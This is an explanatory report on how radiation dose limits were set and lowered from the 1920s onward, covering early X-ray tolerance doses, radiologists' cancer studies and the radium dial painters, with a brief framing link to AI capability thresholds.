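# How accepted limits on radiation exposure were repeatedly lowered, and what this implies for AI capability thresholds

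## What a radiation limit is, who sets it, and how far it has fallen

Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, which is how it damages living cells. X-rays are one form of it, and radioactive substances such as radium give off others. A dose limit is the highest dose a person may receive over a day, a week or a year. Specialists began proposing limits in the 1920s, and the first international one dates from 1934. Expert bodies have since lowered most of them, some more than once. The limit for people who work with radiation fell from roughly 500 millisieverts a year in 1934 to an average of 20 a year in 1990.

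### Measuring a dose

Three different quantities are called "dose". The oldest is exposure, which measures how much electric charge X-rays or gamma rays set free in a small volume of air. Its unit, the roentgen (r), dates from 1928. An instrument can measure exposure directly, but this doesn't establish how much energy a person's body absorbs.

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its modern unit is the gray, equal to one joule per kilogram. An older unit, the rad, is a hundredth of a gray.

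Equal energies do not do equal harm, so protection specialists weight the absorbed dose. The advisory body known as the ICRP set out the current two-step scheme in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007). The first step multiplies the absorbed dose in an organ by a factor for the type of radiation: 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 20 for the alpha particles that radium emits. This gives the organ's equivalent dose, in sieverts (H = Σ wᵣD). The second step multiplies each organ's equivalent dose by that organ's share of the total harm and adds up the results to give the effective dose for the whole body (E = Σ wₜH). The shares sum to 1. The lungs' share is 0.12, so 10 millisieverts to the lungs alone makes an effective dose of 1.2 millisieverts. Texts from before about 1980 use the rem, which is 10 millisieverts.

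Because of this averaging, a small organ can receive a high dose that barely raises the total, so the ICRP sets separate limits for the skin and for the lens of the eye.

Natural background radiation gives most people 2 or 3 millisieverts a year, and a CT scan of the abdomen gives about 10. A worker exposed at today's average limit therefore receives the dose from about two such scans a year. A worker exposed at the 1934 limit would have received the dose from about one scan a week.

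### Two kinds of harm, and why a threshold is not a limit

A large dose of radiation kills enough cells to injure tissue and can cause burns, cataracts or sterility. These injuries, now called tissue reactions and formerly deterministic effects, appear only above some dose and get worse as the dose rises further. For cancer, the dose affects the chance that a person will develop the disease years or decades later, but not how severe it will be. Specialists call harms of this type stochastic effects and include inherited mutations among them.

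A biological threshold is a dose below which a given harm does not occur. Nobody can find the exact dose at which a risk becomes nil, so *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions* (Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues, 2012) uses the dose that produces the harm in 1% of people as a working definition. It also notes that the threshold for most late injuries falls as researchers follow an exposed group for longer, because new cases keep appearing. A biological threshold therefore depends partly on convention and partly on the length of follow-up. Most thresholds are still high compared with the doses people receive in ordinary work. The statement kept the ICRP's earlier judgement that a single dose of up to about 0.1 gray does not impair the function of any tissue.

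A dose limit is a decision about how much radiation people may receive, and biology informs that decision without settling it. The ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) states that a framework for protection has to include social as well as scientific judgements, because the aim is to protect people without unduly restricting useful work. The decision looks fairly simple for tissue reactions, since a committee can estimate the threshold and keep doses below it, but even there the threshold and the limit are not directly comparable. Stewart and colleagues put the threshold for cataracts at about 0.5 gray in total, however slowly the dose arrives, whereas the limit for the lens is 20 millisieverts a year. A worker whose eyes received that much from X-rays every year would reach the threshold after twenty-five years.

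The ICRP assumes that no threshold dose exists below which the risk of cancer from radiation is zero, so whoever sets a limit has to choose how much risk is acceptable. In 1990 it estimated the chance of a fatal cancer at 4% per sievert for adult workers. At that rate, a year at 20 millisieverts gives a worker about a 1 in 1,250 chance of a fatal cancer later in life, and a year at 50 millisieverts about a 1 in 500 chance.

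Much of the confusion about the history of radiation protection comes from reading limits as thresholds between harmless and harmful doses. A cut from 50 to 20 could mean that experts once thought 30 harmless and then found that it injures people, but it could also mean that they saw much the same risk and decided to accept less of it.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) is the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose, from high doses down to zero. Under this assumption, the risks from separate exposures add up, which allows the ICRP to sum the exposures into a single effective dose.

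ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is the rule that doses already under the limit must still be reduced as far as cost and circumstances reasonably allow. The limit is therefore a maximum, and doses in a well-run workplace should be some way below it.

### Who sets the limits

The ICRP is a private body with no power to compel anyone. An international congress of radiologists created it in 1928, and it is now a registered charity that draws on about a hundred scientists at a time.

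Its American counterpart grew out of the same congress. The new commission asked each country represented there to organise its own protection work, and in 1929 the US delegate, Lauriston Taylor of the National Bureau of Standards, formed a national committee, now called the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP). According to Meinhold's *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, each medical society named a radiologist and a physicist to the committee, and the manufacturers of X-ray equipment elected two members of their own. Congress chartered the NCRP in 1964, but it has stayed outside government and its guidelines remain advisory, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996). Both bodies have changed their names, but this report uses their modern initials for every period.

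Governments turn this advice into law, usually with a delay. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) incorporates the ICRP's recommendations into international safety standards, and national regulators write similar rules. The IAEA added the ICRP's 1977 recommendations to its standards in 1982 and the 1990 recommendations in 1996. The standards now also include the lower limit for the lens of the eye that the ICRP proposed in 2011. According to the ICRP, virtually all national radiation regulations are based on its advice.

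The American process for setting limits has had more steps. The Federal Radiation Council, created in 1959, drew on the NCRP's expertise to advise the president on general guidance, and each federal agency then set binding standards in its own field. The Environmental Protection Agency took over the council's role in 1970, according to the Institute of Medicine.

The two expert bodies do not always agree. In 1990 the ICRP moved to an average of 20 millisieverts a year. In 1993 the NCRP kept a ceiling of 50 in any one year and added a lifetime cap of 10 millisieverts multiplied by the worker's age. Both had the same studies of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors, which suggests that a limit is a decision rather than a fact about the human body.

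### The limits since 1934

The table lists the main limits as originally stated, each with a rough modern equivalent. The early limits follow Meinhold's wording, and the later ones follow the wording in the ICRP's own history.

| Who or what | Year | Body | Limit as written | Approximate millisieverts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1934 | ICRP | 0.2 r a day | 500 |
| Workers | by 1936 | NCRP | 0.1 r a day | 250 to 300 |
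| Workers | 1949–50 | NCRP, ICRP | 0.3 r a week | 150 |
| Workers | 1956–58 | ICRP, NCRP | running total of 5 rem × (age − 18), at most 3 rem in 13 weeks | 50 on average |
| Workers | 1990 | ICRP | 100 mSv over five years, no year above 50 | 20 on average |
| Public | 1956–58 | ICRP, NCRP | 0.5 rem a year | 5 |
| Public | 1985 | ICRP | 1 mSv a year on average | 1 |
| Lens of the eye | 1949–54 | NCRP, ICRP | 0.3 r a week | 150 |
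| Lens of the eye | 1957–58 | ICRP, NCRP | same formula as for workers' whole-body dose | 50 on average |
| Lens of the eye | 1990 | ICRP | 150 mSv a year | 150 |
| Lens of the eye | 2011 | ICRP | 100 mSv over five years, no year above 50 | 20 on average |

The early figures in the right-hand column are unreliable. A limit of 0.2 r a day comes to 50 r over 250 working days, and one roentgen gives the body very roughly 10 millisieverts, so the table lists 500 millisieverts. But many X-ray beams of the period penetrated poorly, so organs deep in the body could receive far less than the skin did.

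People closer to the events also counted the cuts differently. The *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, an article in the journal *Health Physics*, gives the 1950 reduction as a factor of about two and the next as a factor of about three. In the table, the 1950 cut is more than threefold. If it was a halving, the 1934 limit was closer to 300 millisieverts a year, and the total fall to 1990 was about fifteenfold instead of twenty-five-fold. The ICRP's 2007 history gives a third version, in which the 1934 figure was about ten times the present limit. That matches 500 millisieverts only if "the present limit" means the 50 millisieverts that a worker may receive in a single year. The limit clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain by a factor of about two.

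The meaning of "limit" changed as well. The limits of the 1930s were "tolerance doses", which the body could supposedly bear without harm. In 1954 the NCRP replaced that idea with the more cautious "permissible dose", which Meinhold quotes as one that, in the light of present knowledge, is "not expected to cause appreciable bodily injury" during a person's lifetime. The formula of 1956–58 restricted the total dose over a career more than the dose in any one year, so a 40-year-old worker with no earlier exposure could receive 12 rem (120 millisieverts) in twelve months and stay within the rules. In 1977, as the Institute of Medicine describes it, the ICRP recommended basing standards on acceptable health risks, though workers' yearly limit stayed at 50 millisieverts.

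Today's limits apply only to planned activities, and they exclude patients, whose doctors weigh each dose against its benefit. The ICRP also allows the limits to be relaxed for informed volunteers on urgent rescue work.

Not every limit fell steadily. In the 1950s the lens of the eye shared the whole-body limit, which was about 50 millisieverts a year by 1958. The lens later got its own limit, three times as high. *Radiation dose limits to the lens of the eye*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), gives the terms of the 2011 cut, which brought the limit below its 1958 level for the first time. The limit for the skin has risen from an average of about 100 millisieverts a year under the 1958 formula to 500 today, though regulators now average that dose over a single square centimetre.

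Competent people chose each of these limits, and most of them thought they were being careful. The table doesn't show why each limit looked safe to them, or whether the later cuts corrected mistakes or reflected a change of standards. The American cut of 1949 came after a large programme of wartime experiments that, according to the training text *Maximum Permissible Dose*, had essentially upheld the older figure. The cut of 1990 came after the ICRP had raised its estimate of the cancer risk. Of these two, only the 1990 cut looks like a correction in the ordinary sense.

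The answer also matters for artificial intelligence. AI developers and some governments now set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. They have to choose these thresholds while much of the evidence is still missing.

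## The first tolerance dose, 1925 to 1936: a fraction of the dose that reddens skin

The first numerical limits came from estimates of how much X-ray exposure hospital staff could take without visible injury. By the 1920s X-rays had been injuring people for almost thirty years, so the physicists who made these estimates were familiar with the visible injuries, but they knew much less about harm that took decades to appear.

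### Burns, cancers and rules without numbers

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and during 1896 doctors and engineers reported burned skin and lost hair. Nobody had an instrument that measured the beam reliably, so operators judged a tube by putting a hand in front of it to see how clearly the bones showed on a fluorescent screen or how quickly the skin reddened. Some early fluoroscopists, doctors who examined patients by watching live X-ray images on such a screen, lost fingers. Their hands could receive 6 rad a minute, and at that rate would take about 600 rad, enough to redden the skin, in 100 minutes.

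In December 1896 Wolfram Fuchs, an engineer in Chicago, advised X-ray users to keep exposures short, keep the tube at least 30 centimetres from the body and coat the skin with Vaseline. Specialists still teach the first two precautions, but the Vaseline would have done nothing useful. By 1902 doctors had described the first skin cancers in X-ray workers. That year the Boston dentist William Rollins proposed treating a tube as safe if its stray radiation did not fog a nearby photographic plate within a few minutes. This test allowed roughly 10 rad a day, a figure that reflected the plate's sensitivity and had no biological basis.

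The German radiological society published protection rules in 1913 and its British counterpart followed in 1915, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981). The physicist Lauriston Taylor, who wrote this history and had organised the American committee, describes the radiologists' turn to protection in the mid-1920s as "almost an act of desperation". They feared having to give up X-rays if they could not control the danger, so they wanted a standard that would protect them and still let them work.

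In 1928, the international congress in Stockholm adopted rules that contained no dose limit. They closely followed earlier British rules and restricted staff to seven hours a day and five days a week, with a month's holiday a year and as much time outdoors as possible. Staff who followed the rules may still have received about 1,000 millisieverts a year on average, twice the 1934 limit.

The American committee's first handbook, the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1931), set minimum thicknesses of lead, from 1 millimetre for X-rays generated at 75 kilovolts to 9 millimetres at 300. An inspector can easily measure a sheet of lead, but can't tell from its thickness alone how much radiation a worker receives.

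### Mutscheller's estimate

Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist working in New York, had already proposed a numerical limit. He presented it to the American Roentgen Ray Society in September 1924 and published it in 1925 in *Physical Standards of Protection Against Roentgen Ray Dangers*. He had to use the erythema dose, the amount of X-rays that visibly reddens skin, because the roentgen did not yet exist. An international committee on X-ray units met in London in 1925 but agreed on the roentgen only in Stockholm in 1928 (Taylor, 1958, *History of the ICRU*).

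The dose that reddens skin was a poor unit. One definition from the period was the dose that produced a faint reddening or bronzing in 80% of patients within ten to twenty days. Another was the dose that produced a pronounced reddening in a young blonde, or that made the scalp shed its hair in three weeks. The dose needed for any of these effects varied with the patient's age and complexion, the part of the body, the penetrating power of the beam and the doctor's eyesight. Radiologists used the unit anyway because it was the dose they had to watch when treating patients.

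Mutscheller's reasoning had four steps:

1. He chose X-ray departments with good shielding, where doctors and technicians worked behind lead.
2. He estimated the staff's exposure from the voltage and current of the tube, the filter in the beam, the distance to the worker and the hours of use. This gave about one tenth of an erythema dose a month.
3. He found no sign of radiation injury in any of these people and concluded that the body could tolerate what they were receiving.
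4. He divided the figure by ten for safety, which gave one hundredth of an erythema dose in 30 days.

The conversion to modern units came later. If an erythema dose is about 600 r, the sum is:

600 r ÷ 100 = 6 r in 30 days, and 6 r ÷ 30 = 0.2 r a day.

The result looks more exact than it is. An erythema dose of 500 r would give 0.17 r a day, and 1,000 r would give 0.33. The calculation also spreads the exposure over every day of the month. Over 25 working days, the same 6 r comes to 0.24 r a day.

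This was careful work by the standards of 1925. Mutscheller started from people doing the job, used the best measure available and allowed a tenfold margin, which was probably ample to prevent burns. The weak point was the third step, because an absence of visible injuries is little evidence of safety unless the group is large and has been followed for a long time.

Mutscheller's group was small. Even if he had examined fifty people, an injury rate of 6% would have left all fifty unharmed about one time in twenty. The technicians had also probably worked in modern, well-shielded departments for a decade at most. The hot-cathode tube, which made X-ray output dependable, dates from about 1913, and the high-voltage machines for treating deep tumours were just coming into common use in 1925. Leukaemia can appear 2 to about 25 years after exposure, and solid cancers typically take 25 to 40, so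 most of the cancers this work might cause would not yet have appeared.

The tenfold margin also protected less against cancer than against burns. A large enough cut in dose prevents burns completely, but if cancer risk is proportional to dose, a tenth of the dose still carries a tenth of the risk. At the ICRP's 1990 estimate of a 4% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, a whole-body dose of 500 millisieverts over a year would give a worker about a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer later in life, a risk that no physical examination in 1924 could have revealed.

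### How far Sievert's result confirmed it

Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert published his own estimate in 1925, proposing a tolerance of about one tenth of an erythema dose a year. If an erythema dose is 600 r, this is 60 r a year, compared with 72 r for Mutscheller's figure. Because two physicists in different countries had arrived at almost the same number within months of each other, it looked like a fact about the human body.

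The agreement did rule out some errors. If Mutscheller had miscalculated the output of his tubes or picked unusually hardy technicians, Sievert would probably have reached a different answer. But both men measured in erythema doses, and both treated the absence of visible injury as a sign that an exposure was tolerable. Neither could have detected a cancer that takes thirty years to develop, so their agreement was no evidence about cancer. It was also partly luck, because doctors defined the erythema dose loosely and each man had wide latitude in choosing a safety factor.

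### Why the ICRP chose 0.2 and the Americans 0.1

Once the roentgen was available, committees could express the tolerance dose in a unit that instruments could measure. The ICRP adopted 0.2 r a day in Zurich in July 1934. The American committee used 0.1 r a day, and historians disagree about when and why it chose that figure. The Institute of Medicine dates the American figure to 1936 and describes it as a reduction of the ICRP's limit.

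The committee's own handbooks contradict this. The Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams* is dated 17 March 1934, four months before the Zurich meeting. A note in it treats 0.1 r a day of penetrating X-rays as safe for the whole body, and 5 r a day as the tolerance for the fingers. The Americans had printed their own figure first, so they cannot have cut the international limit. In 1936 the committee repeated the 0.1 r figure in its X-ray rules, the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection*, and called it a "tolerance dose".

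The 1936 rules did not make ordinary X-ray rooms safer either. Their table of minimum lead thicknesses matches the 1931 table at every voltage up to 300 kilovolts. For deep-therapy rooms, they reduced the lead required on surfaces that only scattered radiation could reach, from 3 millimetres to 2 at 200 kilovolts. The tolerance dose appears in the section on machines above 225 kilovolts. The committee had no reliable shielding data for these machines, so it told users to measure the stray radiation instead.

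Part of the gap between 0.1 r and 0.2 r comes from the way people measured. The ICRP's figure referred to the surface of the body, or of a dummy standing in for it, where an instrument also picks up radiation that the body scatters back. Under the 1936 handbook, users were to place an ionisation chamber or a piece of film where the operator would stand, which gives a reading in air. For the beams of the time, scatter from the body would add perhaps 20 to 50%, so a reading of 0.1 r in air corresponds to something like 0.12 to 0.15 r at the skin. The rest of the gap looks like rounding. The American limit was probably a little stricter in practice, though not twice as strict.

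The committee called 0.1 r provisional in its 1936 handbook and advised "generous safety factors". It also acknowledged that exact information on protection at the highest voltages did not exist, and asked anyone with experimental results to send them in. The 1934 radium handbook cautions readers against relying too heavily on its figures. It recommends that technicians get six weeks' holiday a year and monthly blood counts, and that employers tell applicants about the dangers before hiring them.

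The 1934 handbook warns that a normal blood count should not be interpreted as a sign of safety, although an abnormal one is meaningful. The same objection applies to Mutscheller's survey, in which a lack of visible injury was the main evidence that the dose was safe. The committee evidently understood the problem but still needed a number to give to hospitals. According to the Institute of Medicine, this provisional figure for hospital staff stayed in place through the Second World War and governed the exposure of workers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb.

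### What happened to the radiologists

The first strong statistical sign of delayed harm came from death notices. March (1944), in *Leukemia in Radiologists*, reviewed the deaths of American doctors reported in their medical association's journal between 1929 and 1943. Leukaemia caused 8 of the 175 deaths among radiologists, or 4.6%, compared with 0.44% of some 50,000 deaths among other doctors. At the lower rate, fewer than one radiologist would have been expected to die of leukaemia.

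Chance can hardly explain a tenfold difference, even with only eight cases. But a share of deaths is a cruder measure than a death rate, because it also depends on how many people die of other causes and at what ages. March had no measurements of the doses these doctors received, and most of those who died had done much of their work before a numerical limit came into force in 1934. The study therefore shows that the radiologists' exposures were dangerous, but not that exposure at the limit was.

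The longest follow-up is British. Berrington and colleagues (2001), in *100 Years of Observation on British Radiologists*, traced 2,698 men who had registered with a British radiological society between 1897 and 1979. They followed deaths up to the start of 1997 and compared the radiologists with other male doctors, who resembled them in income, education and access to medical care. The comparison depends strongly on when a man entered the profession:

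| First registered | Cancer deaths compared with other doctors |
|---|---|
| 1897–1920 | 75% higher |
| 1921–1935 | 24% higher |
| 1936–1954 | 12% higher |
| 1955–1979 | 29% lower |

The first figure is far outside what chance would produce, but either of the next two, taken alone, could be due to chance. Berrington and colleagues found that cancer deaths among everyone who registered after 1920 were only 4% above the rate for other doctors, which is compatible with no effect.

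But when Berrington and colleagues sorted the same men by time since registration, the cancer risk rose steadily. Among those who had registered more than forty years earlier, cancer deaths were 41% above the rate for other doctors (95% confidence interval 3% to 90%). They thought this was probably a late effect of radiation on men who had registered between 1921 and 1954. They saw no such effect in men who registered after 1954, when doses were lower, and no increase in deaths from other diseases in any group.

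The fall in risk from one generation to the next is good evidence that protection worked. The evidence that the 1934 limit itself reduced risk is weaker, because better tubes, thicker shielding and more caution arrived over the same decades, and because the men who registered from 1921 to 1935 spent some of their careers before the limit and some after it.

### Taylor's claim that nobody was identifiably injured

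In March 1980 Lauriston Taylor told radiation-protection specialists in Jerusalem that no one had been identifiably injured by radiation while working within the first numerical standards (Taylor 1980, *Some Nonscientific Influences on Radiation Protection Standards and Practice*). He attributed those standards to "the NCRP and then the ICRP in 1934". Taylor was exceptionally well informed about the early limits, as he was a founding member of the ICRP and had led the American committee until 1977.

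He was also an interested party. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) notes that he appeared as an expert witness for the US Department of Justice and criticised claims of injury from small doses. From the late 1960s critics accused the two commissions of favouring the nuclear industry, and Taylor usually answered by appealing to the integrity of the scientists involved. None of this makes his statement false, and it can be judged on its wording.

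Taylor's claim depends heavily on the word "identifiably". A radiation burn is fairly easy to identify, and at 0.1 or 0.2 r a day nobody should get one. But a tumour caused by radiation looks the same as any other. Taylor had pointed out in a 1960 lecture in Vienna, *Radiation Hazards in Realistic Perspective*, that every disease radiation can cause also occurs naturally, and that the two cannot always be told apart. No single case of leukaemia could therefore count against his claim. It would have remained true even if exposure within the limit had caused hundreds of deaths from cancer, as long as nobody could say which deaths they were.

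Even some tissue reactions could escape notice in this way. A worker exposed at the ICRP's limit would have received about half a gray to the eyes in a year, if the beam fell on them. Stewart and colleagues later put the threshold for cataracts at a total dose of half a gray. But cataracts are common in old age, so a doctor examining a retired radiologist would have had little reason to attribute them to X-rays.

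The delay before effects appear also made harm harder to detect. In the same Jerusalem lecture, Taylor said that a low dose may take three to five decades to have an effect. For someone who began work in 1934, the effect would appear between 1964 and 1984, a period that had not ended when he spoke. Berrington and colleagues found the clearest excess more than forty years after registration, a point that a British radiologist who registered in 1936 would have reached only in 1976.

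Taylor had a stronger case for the words "within the first numerical standards", since many of the injured radiologists had almost certainly received more than the standards allowed. Estimates for fluoroscopists in the early twentieth century put the dose to the body at 0.006 to 0.06 rad a minute. At those rates, a doctor would reach a daily limit of 0.2 r in about 3 to 33 minutes at the screen. The doctors in March's study, and the earliest group in the British one, therefore provide little evidence about people who stayed within the limit.

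It is nearly impossible to find out which radiologists kept to the limit. Edith Quimby, a physicist in New York, had introduced film badges for laboratory workers in 1923, as Dimitrokali and Rentetzi describe, but most radiologists of that generation left no usable record of their doses. Without such records, critics of the limit can't identify a radiologist who obeyed it and died as a result, and Taylor had no group of people to cite who had worked close to it for decades and then shown normal death rates.

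The men who registered from 1936 to 1954 provide the closest thing to a test of the early limits, since most of them began work under those limits. Receiving the full allowance of 250 to 500 millisieverts a year for twenty years would add up to 5 to 10 sieverts. At a 4% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 20% to 40% of the group would have died of cancers caused by radiation. This calculation is crude, because it applies an estimate meant for much lower doses and assumes that the X-rays reached the whole body. Even so, doses of that size should have raised cancer deaths by far more than the 12% that Berrington and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that most of these radiologists received only a small part of what the limit permitted. If so, their fairly good health is only weak evidence that 0.2 r a day was safe.

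## Radium dial painters and the 1941 limit that was not lowered

Few radiologists who worked under the first X-ray limits left any record of their doses, but people who had swallowed radium kept some of it in their bones, where physicists could still measure it decades later. In 1941 an American committee used such measurements to set a limit of 0.1 microgram for radium inside the body. The committee's evidence was much better than the evidence for the X-ray limits of the time, and expert bodies kept the figure for more than thirty years. In the late 1970s the ICRP began limiting how much of a substance a worker takes in each year, and the 0.1 microgram limit went out of use without ever having been lowered.

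### Radium as a medicine

Doctors knew early on that radium outside the body could burn the skin, but many believed that a little inside the body did good. The companies that extracted radium encouraged this belief. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh supported a medical journal called *Radium*, and the company's laboratory director, Frederick Proescher, reported injecting 34 people. He wrote that patients tolerated up to 1,000 micrograms well, and put the fatal dose at 60,000. These details come from *Radium in Humans* (Argonne National Laboratory, 1994), a history by R. E. Rowland, the first director of Argonne's centre for studying people with radium in their bodies. The American Medical Association approved radium products for internal use in 1914 and withdrew its approval only in 1932, according to Coursey's *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (2022).

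Many of the promoters took radium themselves. C. Everett Field, a New York physician who said he had given 6,000 injections, died of a stroke at 81 with radium in his body. Findley John, who treated hundreds of patients in the Midwest, told an interviewer at 82 that he had taken about 1,000 micrograms. Researchers later traced 29 of John's patients and found that five had developed bone sarcomas (cancers that start in bone) and one a cancer behind the ear. Some of the 29 came to attention because they were ill, so the rate among all his patients was probably lower. But John's long life was clearly a poor guide to his patients' risk.

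The public could also buy radium without seeing a doctor. The best-known product was Radithor, water containing about 2 micrograms of radium per bottle. Its maker sold some 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930. Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh businessman and sportsman, drank about 1,400 of them over several years. He died in 1932 with a decayed jaw, a brain abscess and severe anaemia, and his death ended the sale of Radithor.

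The doctors who examined Byers's body reported 74 micrograms of radium. Researchers who exhumed him in 1965 found 6.1 micrograms. Radium decays far too slowly to explain the difference, so the first figure was about twelve times too high. A committee that relied on measurements like the first one would have thought radium much less dangerous than it is.

### How painters swallowed it, and where it went

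Luminous paint was a mixture of radium and zinc sulphide, which glows when alpha particles strike it. From about 1914, American companies employed young women to paint it on watch dials and instruments, and the work grew rapidly during the First World War. The painters shaped the brush to a point between their lips to get a fine line, swallowing a little paint each time.

Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene at Columbia University, estimated how much paint the dial painters swallowed. He found a factory where the painters pointed their brushes on a cloth, collected the cloths for a week and measured the paint on them. A painter who pointed her brush with her lips could have swallowed about 500 milligrams of paint a day. Estimates of the radium in the paint varied widely, so her daily dose of radium would have been between 2.5 and 17 micrograms.

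About a fifth of the radium in swallowed paint passes into the blood. Even on the lower estimate, a painter would have absorbed 0.5 micrograms a day, or 100 micrograms in 200 working days. That is about the smallest intake at which researchers later found a bone sarcoma.

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone. Most of it leaves again within weeks. Researchers worked out the rate from patients at a state hospital in Elgin, Illinois, whose doctors had given them known amounts of radium as a treatment for mental illness. The fraction *R* left after *t* days was roughly:

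R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

This gives 9% remaining in the body after a month and 0.5% after twenty years. The radium that remains irradiates the surrounding bone for the rest of the person's life, since radium-226 takes 1,600 years to lose half its activity. It also decays into radon, a radioactive gas. The person breathes out some of the gas, but some collects in the air spaces of the skull, where it can cause cancers of the sinuses and of the mastoid bone behind the ear, which Rowland calls head carcinomas.

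Some paint also contained mesothorium, or radium-228, which was cheaper than radium-226. Radium-228 loses half its activity in under six years, but it is about two and a half times as likely as radium-226 to cause a bone sarcoma for the same intake in microcuries, a unit of radioactivity. Researchers used micrograms and microcuries interchangeably for radium-226 because one microgram of it has an activity of one microcurie.

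### How doctors recognised the harm

In 1924 the dentist Theodor Blum described a dial painter whose jawbone was infected and decaying, and named the condition "radium jaw". She had worked for the company later called the US Radium Corporation, in Orange, New Jersey. The company had already asked three Harvard investigators to inspect the plant. They suspected radium, but the company had them delay publication until 1925 because it faced lawsuits.

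In 1925 Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, and his colleagues detected gamma rays coming from living painters and radon in their breath, which showed directly that the painters had radium inside them. Martland misjudged some details, listing the spleen, liver and bone marrow among the main places where radium settled and attributing the decay of the jaw to particles of paint stuck to the gums. When chemists examined the exhumed body of a painter named Amelia Maggia in 1927, they found 99% of the radioactivity in her skeleton.

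Martland reported in 1929 that two of fifteen people whose deaths he attributed to radium had bone sarcomas. By 1931 the count for the Orange plant was five of eighteen deaths. As Taylor pointed out, a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other. But only about 750 people in a million develop a bone sarcoma over a lifetime, so five among eighteen deaths could not be a coincidence.

The company had meanwhile hired Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that dial painting posed no industrial hazard. A year later he described a Connecticut painter who had broken her thigh bone without falling and whose body contained a large amount of radium. By 1928 he accepted that radioactive material was the cause, but the company did not. In a June 1928 letter, its president complained that the company had hired many people who were already unfit, and that the public now blamed radium for all their illnesses.

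Five painters, including two of Maggia's sisters, had by then sued. Their expert was Elizabeth Hughes, who had calibrated radium at the Bureau of Standards in 1919–20 and then worked for the company. According to Coursey, Hughes had each woman breathe through a row of drying bottles into an electroscope, an instrument whose charged metal leaf falls faster when the air around it is radioactive. For all five women, the leaf fell at least twice as fast as normal.

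The company's experts, including Flinn, examined the women in April 1928 and reported finding no radium. Flinn held his electroscope 60 to 90 centimetres away, with a table partly in the way, while Martland had placed his 46 centimetres above the patient's chest. Distance alone would have reduced Flinn's signal to between a quarter and just over half of Martland's. The company settled in June without admitting liability. In November, the company's own scientists repeated the test with Gioacchino Failla, a hospital physicist from New York, who found that all five women were radioactive.

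The Bureau's staff calibrated the instruments for the US Public Health Service's 1929–30 national survey of dial workers. Lip-pointing had largely stopped by 1927, but the survey found up to 3.5 micrograms of radium in workers who had started since then, compared with up to 11.3 in those who had started earlier. The survey's gamma-ray method gave readings as high as 0.8 for people who had never worked with radium, so nobody could have used it to enforce a limit of 0.1.

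### How the committee arrived at 0.1 microgram

Robley Evans, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made such small amounts of radium measurable during the 1930s. He measured the radon a person breathed out, used a Geiger counter to measure the gamma rays from the radon that decayed inside the body, and added the two. According to his 1960 progress report, *Radium and Mesothorium Poisoning and Dosimetry and Instrumentation Techniques in Applied Radioactivity*, a person carrying 0.1 microgram of radium breathes out about one picocurie of radon per litre of air. In the same report, his laboratory's totals agreed with Argonne's to within about 25% for the seven people whom both laboratories had measured by both methods.

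In 1941 the US Navy wanted luminous instruments and a safety standard for the people who would paint them. The Bureau of Standards assembled a committee of nine, chaired by its physicist Leon Curtiss. The members included Evans, Martland and Failla, and also Flinn, who had once denied that there was a hazard. They had reliable measurements on 27 people:

| Radium still in the body | People | Condition |
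|---|---|---|
| 0.5 micrograms or less | 7 | no symptoms |
| 1.2 to 23 micrograms | 20 | all had symptoms |

The committee chose 0.1 microgram, a twelfth of the lowest burden seen with injury and a fifth of the highest seen without it. The data would have supported 0.2 or 0.05 just as well. Evans later recalled that the members had looked for a level at which they would be perfectly comfortable if their own wives and daughters carried it. Coursey repeats his account and notes that the published handbook left this reasoning out. The figure was a judgement about acceptable risk, although the committee called it a tolerance level.

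The seven healthy people were weak evidence by themselves. If 35% of people with such burdens eventually fell ill, all seven members of a group that size would stay healthy about one time in twenty. The twenty people who were ill were stronger evidence. Mutscheller had surveyed only healthy staff, but the committee could estimate roughly the burden at which injuries began and set its limit well below that.

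The limit had a second safety margin. The 27 people had swallowed or been given their radium many years before, and most of it had since left their bodies. By the Elgin formula, a person holding 1.2 micrograms after twenty years would have held about 20 micrograms one month after taking it in. But the committee treated 0.1 microgram as a level no worker should exceed at any time, including the first weeks. Rowland estimates that this added another safety factor of ten to a hundred.

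### What fifty years of follow-up found

Evans's group at MIT and a group at Argonne continued to find and measure people with radium in their bodies, and the two studies merged in 1969. The researchers traced former workers through employment lists, city directories and old factory photographs, and exhumed more than a hundred bodies. The US Department of Energy ended the work in 1993, when over a thousand of the people measured were still alive.

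By then, researchers had measured 2,383 people who had taken in radium, and Rowland counts 64 with bone sarcomas and 32 with head carcinomas among them. At the ordinary rate, a group of that size would be expected to have about two bone sarcomas over a lifetime. Rowland ranked everyone by how much radium had entered their blood and found no bone sarcomas among the 2,101 people with the lowest intakes. All 64 people with bone sarcomas were among the 282 with the highest intakes, nearly one in four of that group.

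The lowest intake that led to a bone sarcoma was equivalent to 100 micrograms of radium-226, in a woman who began painting dials in 1918 and was diagnosed 63 years later. The lowest intake recorded for a head carcinoma was about 26 micrograms, in a man whose father, a physician, had given him radium water when he was six to eight years old. Rowland thinks that figure is too low, because growing bones shed radium quickly. The next lowest intake for a head carcinoma was 78 micrograms.

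The boy's case makes it hard to treat the 1941 limit as a safe body burden. In a 1987 study of a case that matches his, Keane and Mays put the radium he retained at about 0.027 micrograms, roughly a quarter of the limit. He had certainly carried much more as a child, so he would have exceeded the limit then, but a doctor who measured him in middle age would have found him well below it.

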